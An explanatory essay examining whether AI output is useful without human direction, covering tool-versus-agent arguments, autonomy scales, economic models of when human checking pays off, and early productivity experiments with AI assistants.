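# Do AI systems have practical value without human direction? The debate over AI as a tool and AI as an autonomous agent

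## The claim, its rivals, and the four kinds of human input

The dispute over whether AI systems have practical value without human direction is about where the usefulness of AI output comes from. Systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, produce text, computer code and analyses on request, and newer ones carry out long series of actions on a computer. Some people regard the results as a curiosity until a person has checked and corrected them. Others regard the newest systems as workers that finish jobs with little help. A large group in between finds AI very useful and attributes this to the people who use it. The answer matters to firms deciding how many people a piece of work still needs, and to the people who do that work.

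Most of the argument turns on the words novelty, tool and agent. A novelty draws attention because it is new but does no work anyone would pay for. A tool does something useful only while a person directs it. An agent, as the industry uses the word, is an AI system equipped with software tools that let it act, for instance by running code, editing files or sending messages. (Software tools are programs that the system can call on. An agent may use them without being a tool itself.)

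A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a program that finds commands in the model's text, runs them and returns the results to the model as more text. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or a limit stops it. A model's harness is the software, instructions and tests that people build around it so that it can work on its own.

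People who call AI a novelty are usually judging a particular product. In an interview for Glide's *How AI experts assess value over hype* (2025), Clark Dong, head of generative-AI development at ClearObject, called OpenAI's agent Operator more or less a novelty. He compared it to a dog that fetches a beer from the fridge: people can do the job faster and more accurately, but the dog is fun to watch. ClearObject sells AI services, so Dong was not criticizing the industry from outside. But he was judging one product in March 2025, not AI in general, and he expected agents to become useful once they had access to a user's context, preferences and databases.

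### One market report, four kinds of input

Suppose a furniture maker commissions a market report to decide whether to sell garden benches in Portugal. The sales director writes a brief asking for a report that covers only wooden benches, gives three years of sales figures, names the main competitors and makes a recommendation the board can vote on. This is specification, which means saying what the work is and what counts as done. The first draft includes plastic furniture, so the director asks for a new one without it. This is steering, which means correcting or redirecting the work while it goes on. Somebody then opens the cited sources and adds up the totals again, which is verification. Finally, the director puts the figures into next year's budget, defends the recommendation before the board and takes the blame if the benches do not sell. This is integration, which means fitting accepted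 output into an organisation and taking responsibility for it.

The director would do all of this for a human consultant too, so showing that AI "needs people" proves rather little. The interesting questions are how much more direction the AI needs than the consultant would, and whether providing that extra direction takes as much time as the AI saves.

AI also affects the four inputs differently. A good first draft may need no steering. Machines can do part of the verification, since a spreadsheet formula will catch a wrong total, but it won't show that the report has left out the largest competitor. A specification can run to one line or forty pages, and a client who writes forty pages has already done a good part of the report. Integration is probably the hardest to hand over, because a board wants a person who can answer for the advice.

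### Three versions of the claim

The strong version holds that AI output has no practical value without substantial human labour. One kind of work is enough to test it. If people regularly pay for or rely on output that took only a short request and a glance, the strong version is false for that kind of work. Its defenders can reply that engineers built the harness and millions of people wrote the text from which the model learned. That is true, but this labour is spread over every later use, like the labour of designing a pocket calculator. A fair test counts the hours spent on the particular job and treats the shared labour separately.

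According to the middle version, AI output has value only when a person steers the work or repairs the result. A good brief does not count as steering. So this version fails if agents turn briefs into finished work that a client would have accepted from a professional, with no correction during or after the work. Experiments in which people's corrections make the result worse would also count against it. A person who checks the work and changes nothing is a harder case. If they find a report sound and pass it on, the report was already good, but nobody could safely have acted on it before the check. The value of unchecked output depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. A report that is right nineteen times in twenty may be very useful to someone listing towns to visit, and nearly worthless to someone who must recheck every figure anyway.

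The weak version of the claim is only that people must still choose the goals and define what counts as done. Refuting it would take an AI system that picked a problem nobody had assigned, set its own standard of success, and produced something people then wanted. Even that might not be enough, because somebody switched the system on for some purpose, and a determined defender can always call that purpose the goal. Practical value also means value to someone, so it depends on what a person wants, whatever the machine did. Read this way, the weak version cannot be refuted, so we learn little about AI from it. It becomes a claim about the world again if it is about how much people must specify. Someone who asks a system to "find the company a new market" specifies much less than someone who asks it to "compare these four competitors in this format," and hands over most of what the director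 used to decide.

People often switch between the strong and weak versions of the claim in public argument. Some critics assert the strong version, then defend only the weak one when they meet a counterexample, without acknowledging the change. Some enthusiasts think that refuting the strong version also refutes the weak one.

### Augmentation, automation and degrees of autonomy

People can divide work with AI through augmentation or automation. In augmentation, a person stays engaged by iterating, learning or checking each step. In automation, a person hands over a step or a task and takes no part in doing it. The director who argues with a chatbot over every chapter is augmenting, while the one who sends the brief and collects the finished report is automating. A firm may do both in one project, for example by automating the sums and staying closely involved in the recommendation.

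An AI system is more autonomous the more it decides and does between one human input and the next. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and the car industry has its levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the user. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

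| User's role | Who plans the work | What happens with the example request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The agent suggests searches, summarises pages on demand and completes lines of code |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | The agent reads and summarises reports; the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | The agent asks which literature to pursue; the user can comment and pause but cannot take control |
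| 4. Approver | The agent | The user supplies a login and confirms the format of the report |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent delivers a full report with analysis and charts; the user can watch the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues' main argument is that developers choose how autonomous a system is separately from how capable it is. The same model, software tools and computer can be used at every level of autonomy. A capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, and a modest one can run unattended if its task is simple. Records of people closely supervising AI therefore do not prove that the AI needed it, since the supervision may reflect caution, habit or the layout of the product. An agent's working alone also does not prove that the result was good.

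Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much direction an agent needs, called an assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a task with no help. If it falls short of a set threshold, they run it again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The result is the least user involvement that produces acceptable work. This is close to a direct test of the middle version, which predicts that useful work never passes in the early rounds. The method is laborious because one task may take five rounds.

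Feng and colleagues are cautious about the top level, where small errors can compound over many steps and the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they accept that a user can make things worse, for example when the material is too complicated for the user to follow. Their scale is of limited use in this dispute because they define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Even at the fifth level someone has asked for something, so the weak version holds by definition. That user may be another AI agent, but then the same question applies to that agent. The levels also describe involvement during the work and leave out most of the checking and integration afterward.

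Scales can use the same terms differently. In an earlier scale included in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a person invokes it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human. The earlier scale also reserves "agent" for fully autonomous AI. According to a note in the compendium, most systems now sold as agents do not meet that definition.

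### Who holds what

The oldest text in the dispute is a set of notes that the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but nobody had built. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She did not mean this as a put-down, though later writers often quote it as one. In an earlier note, she wrote that such an engine might have almost incalculable value for computations too long for people to finish or to get right. Her example was a set of about 295 coefficients of the moon's motion, of which only 101 agreed exactly across the calculations then in print. She thought that inventing arbitrary series for the engine to compute would hardly rank above "a kind of philosophical amusement".

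Lovelace required people to know the series of operations as well as the goal. A client who asks a language model for a market report does not specify the operations and usually could not. Lovelace's condition therefore no longer describes the machines, and anyone who cites her remark today needs a separate argument for the weaker condition that people must supply the goals.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) came closer to the present debate. Licklider, an American psychologist and later a computing pioneer, observed that the human operator of older machinery had supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion", a list similar to the four inputs above. He hoped for a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results, while computers did the "routinizable" work in between. In 1957 he recorded his own working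 day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He admitted that one person observing himself was a thin sample.

Licklider described the partnership between people and computers as an interim that might last ten years or five hundred. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of its work. People who cite Licklider for the view that AI will always be a tool tend to leave out this time limit.

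The most direct statement of the tool view is *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. It responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim on American television that AI is an agent, not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on its own conduct, and that machines currently do none of this. Margaryan also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaboration requires parties of comparable moral standing. The essay concludes that AI should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes.

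Harari repeated the opposite claim at Davos in January 2026. He argued that a knife is a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, whereas AI "is a knife that can decide by itself" (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He was concerned about power, specifically who controls such systems and whether states should recognise them as legal persons.

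Neither position settles whether AI does useful work unaided. Margaryan could be right that AI has no intentions, and an AI agent could still deliver a good report. Harari could be right that AI makes its own decisions, even if most of those decisions are poor. Margaryan's conclusion is also partly about how people ought to treat AI, and productivity figures cannot refute that part.

*Just a metatool*, by Jon Dron, a professor at Athabasca University in Canada, gives the clearest way out of the choice between tool and agent. Dron sets five conditions for a tool. It is an object, it has a purpose, it extends what somebody can do, the person performs organised actions with it, and it changes something other than itself. A dish sponge meets these conditions, but a dishwasher doesn't, because it organises the washing itself once loaded. Dron calls it an appliance. A sheepdog isn't a tool either,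 though the shepherd's commands are. Generative AI fails for the same reason. The prompts are the tools, and the system then does the work by a process that its user neither designs nor can inspect. Dron suggests calling it a "metatool", a thing that uses tools to do people's bidding.

The dishwasher deserves more attention than Harari's knife because it has no intentions and starts nothing on its own, yet it is useful with nobody steering it. So practical value without steering does not require agency in either Margaryan's or Harari's sense. Dron accepts something like the weak version, since these systems act on their users' intentions and have none of their own. The worry in the post is that people who call AI a tool overrate their own part in the output.

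In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow focuses on who is in charge. Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and a person who serves as a machine's assistant a reverse centaur. Doctorow acted as a centaur when looking for a half-remembered quotation. Doctorow ran about 30 hours of podcasts through Whisper, a free transcription model, did other things for an hour or two, then searched the text and checked the quotation against the audio. The example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer whose summer reading list, in a supplement from the publisher Hearst, recommended books that did not exist. The writer had written nearly all of the supplement's 64 pages, work that would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow says the writer's real job was to take the blame for errors.

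The two cases involved different kinds of human input. Doctorow chose Whisper's task and verified one sentence, but he did not steer the system, and the rest of the transcripts were useful without anyone reading them through. This is some evidence against the middle version, at least for transcription. The Hearst case shows that a person can be present without directing the system. Someone was formally in the loop, and the list was integrated, since it went to print under a byline, but no one verified it.

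Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026), which takes up Doctorow's centaurs, gives the plainest defence of the middle version. It argues that AI is powerful when a person evaluates its suggestions and makes the final decision, and tends to do very badly when it replaces the person's thinking. The writer draws on experience with an AI editor, which works well because it has a style guide and sample articles, and with the coding agent Claude Code, whose plans the writer questions at length before building anything. This is good evidence that careful direction can help, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, because the writer describes no attempt to leave the agent alone and judge the result.

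Much of the heat in this debate comes from money. In a lecture quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow says AI companies promise investors an AI that can do your job, with your salary split between your boss and the AI company. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI runs on, has given the industry's version. According to *NVIDIA GTC Washington, D.C. Keynote with CEO Jensen Huang*, a summary of a 2025 speech, he presented AI as work rather than a tool, calling Excel a tool and agents workers. *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he imagined Nvidia in ten years with 75,000 people and 7.5 million agents. Four months later, according to *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings* (Liang, 2026), he said people should treat agents as tools and not as humanlike beings. The two labels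 are compatible if "worker" describes who does the work and "tool" describes what sort of thing does it. But Huang has a large stake in the answer and used both labels within a year, so they are poor evidence of what AI is.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

Hardly any study observes all four inputs at once, so each kind of evidence needs separate treatment. Economic models can show when human checking is worth its cost, and whether a person should check every step or only the end of an AI chain, a run of consecutive steps that AI does before anyone looks. These models assume a cost of checking. Experiments that give people an AI assistant measure what the person and the AI achieve together while the person steers, so a large gain is consistent with all three versions of the claim. Finding out whether the steering helped requires a comparison with AI working alone.

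Tests of agents on whole jobs deliberately remove steering and repair, so they bear directly on the middle version. But the testers still choose the jobs, write the briefs and judge the results, so even a perfect score would not refute the weak version. Usage records show who makes the decisions during real work, but only until the user closes the window. They don't show whether the user then threw the output away or spent hours fixing it, and the companies that hold most of these records also sell the product.

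Market data begin at about that point. They show whether people ended up using the output, which depends heavily on integration, but not who did the work. Surveys cover the checking and rework that logs miss inside firms, but respondents' memories and interests shape the answers. Documented cases can trace all four kinds of human input through a single piece of work, though people seldom write up routine ones.

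Anyone who pools these sources will wrongly count an unaided agent's failed test against AI that people use profitably every day under supervision, and will mistake a gain that depended on constant supervision for proof of autonomy.

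## What economic models say about when a person is needed

Economists who model AI at work usually assume that the AI sometimes fails and that people's time is scarce, then work out how a firm would arrange the job to save the most time. Such a model can show what the need for people depends on and how suddenly that need can change, but not whether today's systems need people, because the modeller chooses how often the AI fails.

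### One check or three

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to have anything to sell. Each step can be done manually or by AI. An AI step is augmented if a person checks the output, and automated if the output goes straight to the next step. The model allows automated steps only inside an AI chain, and a person always checks the chain's last output. The model therefore assumes some human verification and solves for how many checks are worth paying for.

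Suppose that writing a request and checking the result together take t minutes, and that the AI succeeds with probability q. If the person retries until an attempt succeeds, that takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected human time is t/q. A chain of steps with one check at the end succeeds only if every step does. With three equally reliable steps, the chance of success is q³ and the expected time is t/q³. The person makes one check per attempt instead of three, but more attempts fail.

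The furniture maker's market report has three steps, which are collecting the figures, analysing them and drafting the text. Each step takes a person 60 minutes by hand, or 180 minutes in all. With AI, one round of prompting and checking takes 10 minutes. The table gives the expected human time in minutes.

| Chance that the AI gets a step right | Check every step | Chain two steps, check the third separately | Chain all three, check once |
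|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.58 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 19.5 |
| 0.95 | 31.6 | 21.6 | 11.7 |

Checking every step takes 30/q minutes and the full chain takes 10/q³, so the two are equal when q is about 0.58. If the firm can also chain only two of the steps, that option is fastest when q is between 0.5 and about 0.62, so the number of human checks falls from three to two to one as the AI improves. In the full chain, the person writes the request, judges the result and starts again if it is bad, but does not steer the AI in between.

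In the table, a check takes 10 minutes however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking time doesn't depend on the chain's length. For a market report this looks optimistic, since a wrong sales figure collected at the start may not be visible in the finished text. If checking the whole chain takes 25 minutes instead, then at a q of 0.8 the chain takes 48.8 minutes, longer than checking every step. The chain is faster only if the AI gets each step right more than 91 per cent of the time.

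Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check. They argue that chaining would still save time as long as each added step adds less checking time than the step would take on its own. This example meets that condition, because each added step adds 7.5 minutes of checking and would take 12.5 minutes on its own. Chaining still takes more time here because the person repeats the longer check after every failure.

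When checking takes little time, however, the best plan in the model can be to give AI a step that it does badly. In an example from the paper, a worker needs 25 minutes for a first step that AI completes 95 per cent of the time, 6 minutes for an awkward second step that AI completes only 30 per cent of the time, and 8 minutes for an easy third. If each step is assigned separately, the person does the first two and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is 15.6 minutes. If the person took back the awkward step, the chain would break, and somebody would have to do or check the 25-minute step separately. But the chain succeeds only about one time in four, so the person has to reject roughly three bad results for each good one, and the saving depends on their never accepting a bad one.

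The model also explains why better AI may seem to make little difference for a long time and then a great deal. In another example, a worker needs 14 minutes for two steps, one AI-hard and one AI-easy, and a single index of AI quality runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 it uses AI for the easy step only, and total time falls from 14 minutes to just over 10. Above 0.92 it chains both steps, and total time falls to 4 minutes as the index reaches 1. The improvement from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves more time than the improvement from 0.5 to 0.92. Total time falls continuously, but each further improvement saves more than twenty-five times as much once the firm reorganises. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also find abrupt switches in a model where a task goes to whichever of person or AI costs less after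 an allowance for risk. A firm that sees modest returns from closely supervised AI therefore can't conclude that the AI will always need that supervision.

### When people miss mistakes

The formula t/q holds only if checking finds every failure. Suppose the person checking the market report catches nine failures in ten. At a q of 0.8, the chain then takes 17.8 minutes instead of 19.5, because the person accepts some bad drafts and stops. About 9 per cent of the accepted reports contain a mistake.

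In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a sensible person should keep checking a draft for mistakes. In the model, if a draft contains a mistake, each further minute of checking is equally likely to find it. Lijo's example is a mistake that takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to clean up if it gets out. When 10 per cent of drafts are faulty, the person should check each for about 12 minutes. At 1 per cent, less than a minute is enough. Below about 0.85 per cent, checking takes more time than it saves, so the person should stop.

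That threshold is a clear condition for doing without human verification, and it depends on the stakes as much as on the AI. Establishing that an AI meets it is expensive, because a firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent. Above the threshold, a better AI in Lijo's model speeds up the work but doesn't lower the rate of mistakes that get through, because a well-informed person checks less as the AI improves.

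Overestimating the AI's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In the same example, a person who believes the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as it does saves about 12 minutes per task at first, but loses 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra mistakes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, against none when it was given the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the reasoning more than any claim about office workers.

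People can check AI output, feel confident and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did Python programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or defective in ways that passed the automatic tests. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults, so the cost of verifying output can rise as it becomes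 very accurate.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that steps fail independently, which makes chaining look worse than it is when failures bunch together. If an AI tends to get every step right on an ordinary report and every step wrong on an awkward one, a three-step chain succeeds more often than q³. In the extreme case, the chain is as reliable as a single step, and at a q of 0.8 it takes only 12.5 minutes.

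The assumption that retries are independent is more doubtful, and this one makes AI look better than it is. An AI that failed because it lacked some fact about Portuguese retailers will probably fail again. Suppose it always gets 80 per cent of steps right and never the other 20. Retrying is then useless, so the best plan is to try each step once and do the failures by hand. That takes an average of 22 minutes per step instead of 12.5, still far less than the 60 minutes a step takes by hand. Some failures also do damage that a fresh attempt cannot undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes long runs in which the agent stores and reuses an early error, causing more errors, and others whose effects outside the system remain after the software returns to an earlier state. An email sent to the wrong customer is one example.

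Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human help a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark called READY, on which two systems working alone were within 0.3 points of each other in accuracy. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2 per cent and the other at 29.6 per cent. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, advises buyers to ask whether a system can tell when it is wrong and whether its citations lead to real passages. It holds that if checking costs much less than producing, as it does when software copies fields from forms, a tool pays for itself even if people review everything, but that it does not if checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

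Machines can lower the cost of checking work in some fields, most of all in mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a formal proof. In other fields, the gap between the cost of producing work and the cost of checking it may widen. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of production faster than the cost of checking, and that competition then pushes firms to use unchecked output. If that is right, the spread of unsupervised AI is weak evidence that supervision has become unnecessary.

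### Do real workflows look like chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on two collections of work processes. One is O\*NET, a US government database that splits more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. It doesn't record the order of the tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, arrange them. The other is a business-process catalogue from the American Productivity & Quality Center, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, which practitioners had put in order. To see which steps people do with AI, the researchers used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, the chatbot it sells. Those records don't cover other AI products.

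The model predicts that AI-executed steps cluster together, and they do. Runs of these steps averaged 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both higher than in 1,000 random shuffles of the data. The runs are still short, since an average of 1.0 would mean that no two AI steps were adjacent.

Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. Allowing for differences between occupations or types of activity reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. The model also predicts that people use less AI where the steps suited to it are scattered among steps that are not. In the business processes, more scattered groups did have clearly lower AI use, even with the same share of suitable steps. In O\*NET, the estimates were close to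 zero and statistically insignificant, perhaps because a language model had guessed the order of the tasks.

These are associations, as the paper stresses. Adjacent tasks may both use AI because they resemble each other, and the controls only partly account for that. A bigger gap for the question of human direction is that the tests count both automated and augmented steps as AI-executed, so a person may carefully check the work between two consecutive AI steps. The tests support the idea that people adopt AI in clusters, but they do not show that anyone hands over a whole chain and checks only the final result.

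### The weakest link

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Economists use the accident to illustrate production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to jobs by multiplying together the quality of each task to get the value of the output. If AI does nine tasks perfectly and a hurried person does the tenth at half quality, the output is worth half as much as it could be. Automating the nine tasks also frees the person to concentrate on the tenth, so the remaining human work becomes more valuable and pay can rise. Like Demirer and colleagues, they find that automation tends to come in bundles of tasks, even when the technology improves smoothly.

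On a larger scale, the argument is that a process moves only as fast as its slowest necessary stage, or weak link. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a computer on a desk today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive". Computing became almost free, but productivity was still limited by the scarce things used alongside it.

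A standard formula puts a number on this. Let A be the output of the stages that AI does and H the work of the stages that people do, such as verifying, approving and integrating. Final output Y under a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, usually shortened to CES, is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one input makes up for too little of the other. When σ is zero, it can't, as in Demirer and colleagues' workflows, where the firm needs every step. If σ is 0.25, which matches an estimate from software data, then ρ is −3. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. As A grows without limit and human effort stays fixed, the A term approaches zero and Y approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Unlimited AI output upstream therefore raises final output by only 26 per cent.

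| Upstream AI output | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Ten times as much | 1.26 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2 | no limit |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, doubling the AI's output achieves most of the gain possible from increasing it. The furniture maker can get a thousand market reports in a morning, but most of them would add little because its board still meets only once a month.

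Three changes would raise or remove the ceiling. People whom AI has freed from writing reports could move to judging them, and doubling H would double the ceiling, to 2.52. A firm could redesign the process so that AI output replaces human work more easily, which raises σ, and at a σ of 1 the ceiling disappears. AI could also take over the remaining human stages, though a ceiling would remain if it took over only some of them. If people kept a tenth of the weight in the formula instead of half, unlimited AI output would raise the total to only 2.2 times its starting level, and if they kept a hundredth, to 4.6 times.

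Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the US economy on the same principle. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had not changed since 1950, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then, even with machines improving at their historical rate, so the gains came mainly from giving machines more tasks. In their forecast based on past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, income would rise without limit around 2060, but only once AI had taken over the last weak links. Much depends on a step they call "heroic", in which they used ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks that firms automated each year.

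The weak-link argument limits how much AI can add, but people who cite it often claim more than that. A 26 per cent rise in output is valuable, so the argument does not support the strong claim that AI has no value without substantial human labour. The weak link also may not be a person giving directions. It may be a laboratory test that takes six weeks or a law that requires a signature. However, Jones (2026) gives an example of human direction as the weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. This is the weak version of the claim in economic terms. Whether it continues to hold depends on whether AI also learns to choose the matrix, which the formula does not predict.

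### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare an AI that can work by itself with an equally knowledgeable AI that can only assist. In their model, every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and somebody with knowledge of 0.6 can solve the easiest 60 per cent of problems. Firms have workers, who take on problems, and solvers, who help when workers get stuck. Each request for help takes some of the solver's time. An autonomous AI can fill either role, but an assist-only AI can only answer questions.

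Suppose that AI agents can solve 60 per cent of their problems, an expert can solve 90 per cent, and each request for help takes a tenth of the expert's time. The expert can answer ten requests, which is enough to support the agents on 25 problems. The agents would solve 15 of these alone and 22.5 with the expert's help. Two thirds of the output therefore needs no human help, but the expert still adds 7.5 solved problems, more than eight times what the expert could solve alone.

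Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, because an AI that may only advise leaves computers idle once everyone who wants advice has it. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which does routine work for them and lets them apply their expertise to many more problems, while the least knowledgeable do better with assist-only AI, which helps them without competing for their jobs. The effects of autonomous AI also depend on its ability. If it knows only as much as ordinary workers did before, it moves some people into problem-solving roles and, if it is weak enough, leaves the least knowledgeable worse off. If it knows as much as the people who previously solved problems for others, the most and least knowledgeable people gain, and those whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose. A government that restricts AI to assisting would therefore give up some output in exchange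 for less inequality.

Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to explain evidence that seems to conflict. Experiments with AI assistants often find the largest gains among less skilled workers, but after ChatGPT appeared, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more senior ones. In their model, AI that can only assist would produce the first pattern, and basic autonomous AI would produce the second. However, the evidence from job advertisements isn't experimental, so other changes in the economy could explain the shift.

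For the dispute over direction, the model's main weakness is that it assumes what the two sides disagree about. Its AI agents work unsupervised by definition. They also ask for help whenever they are stuck, and an unsolved problem yields nothing but does no harm. Nobody in the model has to check a plausible report to find out that it is wrong, so the model leaves out the work of checking, which determines the results in Demirer and colleagues' chains. Real agents that hand in bad work without asking for help would shift some of the expert's time from solving problems to looking for errors.

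The model also assumes that there are always more problems worth solving than people and AI agents can take on, so nobody in it is unemployed. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption and let computing power outgrow the supply of problems. Everyone less knowledgeable than the AI then loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people go on handling the problems the AI cannot solve.

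## Experiments in which people use AI as an assistant

Economic models have to assume how much time people spend directing and checking AI, while experiments can measure whether that time is worth it. Researchers usually recruit people who do a certain kind of work, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and compare the two groups' speed and quality. Because researchers assign the AI at random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the AI and not from the sort of person who chooses to use it. People in both groups remain responsible for the task, and those with AI write the requests, decide what to accept and hand in the result.

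A gain therefore doesn't show how much the person was needed. Suppose somebody writes a market report for a furniture maker in 180 minutes alone and in 108 minutes with AI, a saving of 40 per cent. If the AI is a tool, the report was useful because the person spent those 108 minutes prompting, correcting and checking. If it is an agent that could have done the job alone, its first draft was good enough after ten minutes and the person spent the other 98 on needless polishing. The saving is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, somebody has to grade the AI's draft before the person edits it.

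### Short tasks with clear instructions

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that Noy and Zhang ran in January and February 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, half of them got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Professionals in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used AI. The ChatGPT group took 16 minutes on average instead of 27, and quality rose by 18 per cent. Noy and Zhang also had ChatGPT's unedited drafts graded.

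A third of the group said they had handed in ChatGPT's first output unchanged. Another 53 per cent said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and most for two minutes or less. People who spent longer on the text at that stage did not get better grades. Participants who used ChatGPT also scored no higher than raw ChatGPT text marked by the same graders. The middle version of the claim, that AI output has value only when a person steers or repairs it, did not hold on these tasks, even with a model from early 2023.

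Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks suited the AI. Each could be described in a short prompt, and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. The researchers had therefore already specified the work. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their jobs, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products.

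An earlier programming experiment also gave participants a complete specification. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Half could use GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed and ran on Codex, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Among the 70 who finished, the Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others 161. That is 55.8 per cent less time, though with so few people the true figure could lie anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent. A server counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, so participants did not have to define success and had little to check. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

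### Support staff and consultants

Evidence from ordinary jobs shows smaller gains, which vary from person to person. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as they gained access to an assistant that suggested what to write to customers. The study first circulated in April 2023, so the assistant used an early model. Workers with access resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant was introduced in stages rather than through a randomised trial, so the estimate assumes that the performance of workers who got it early would otherwise have changed in the same way as that of workers who got it late.

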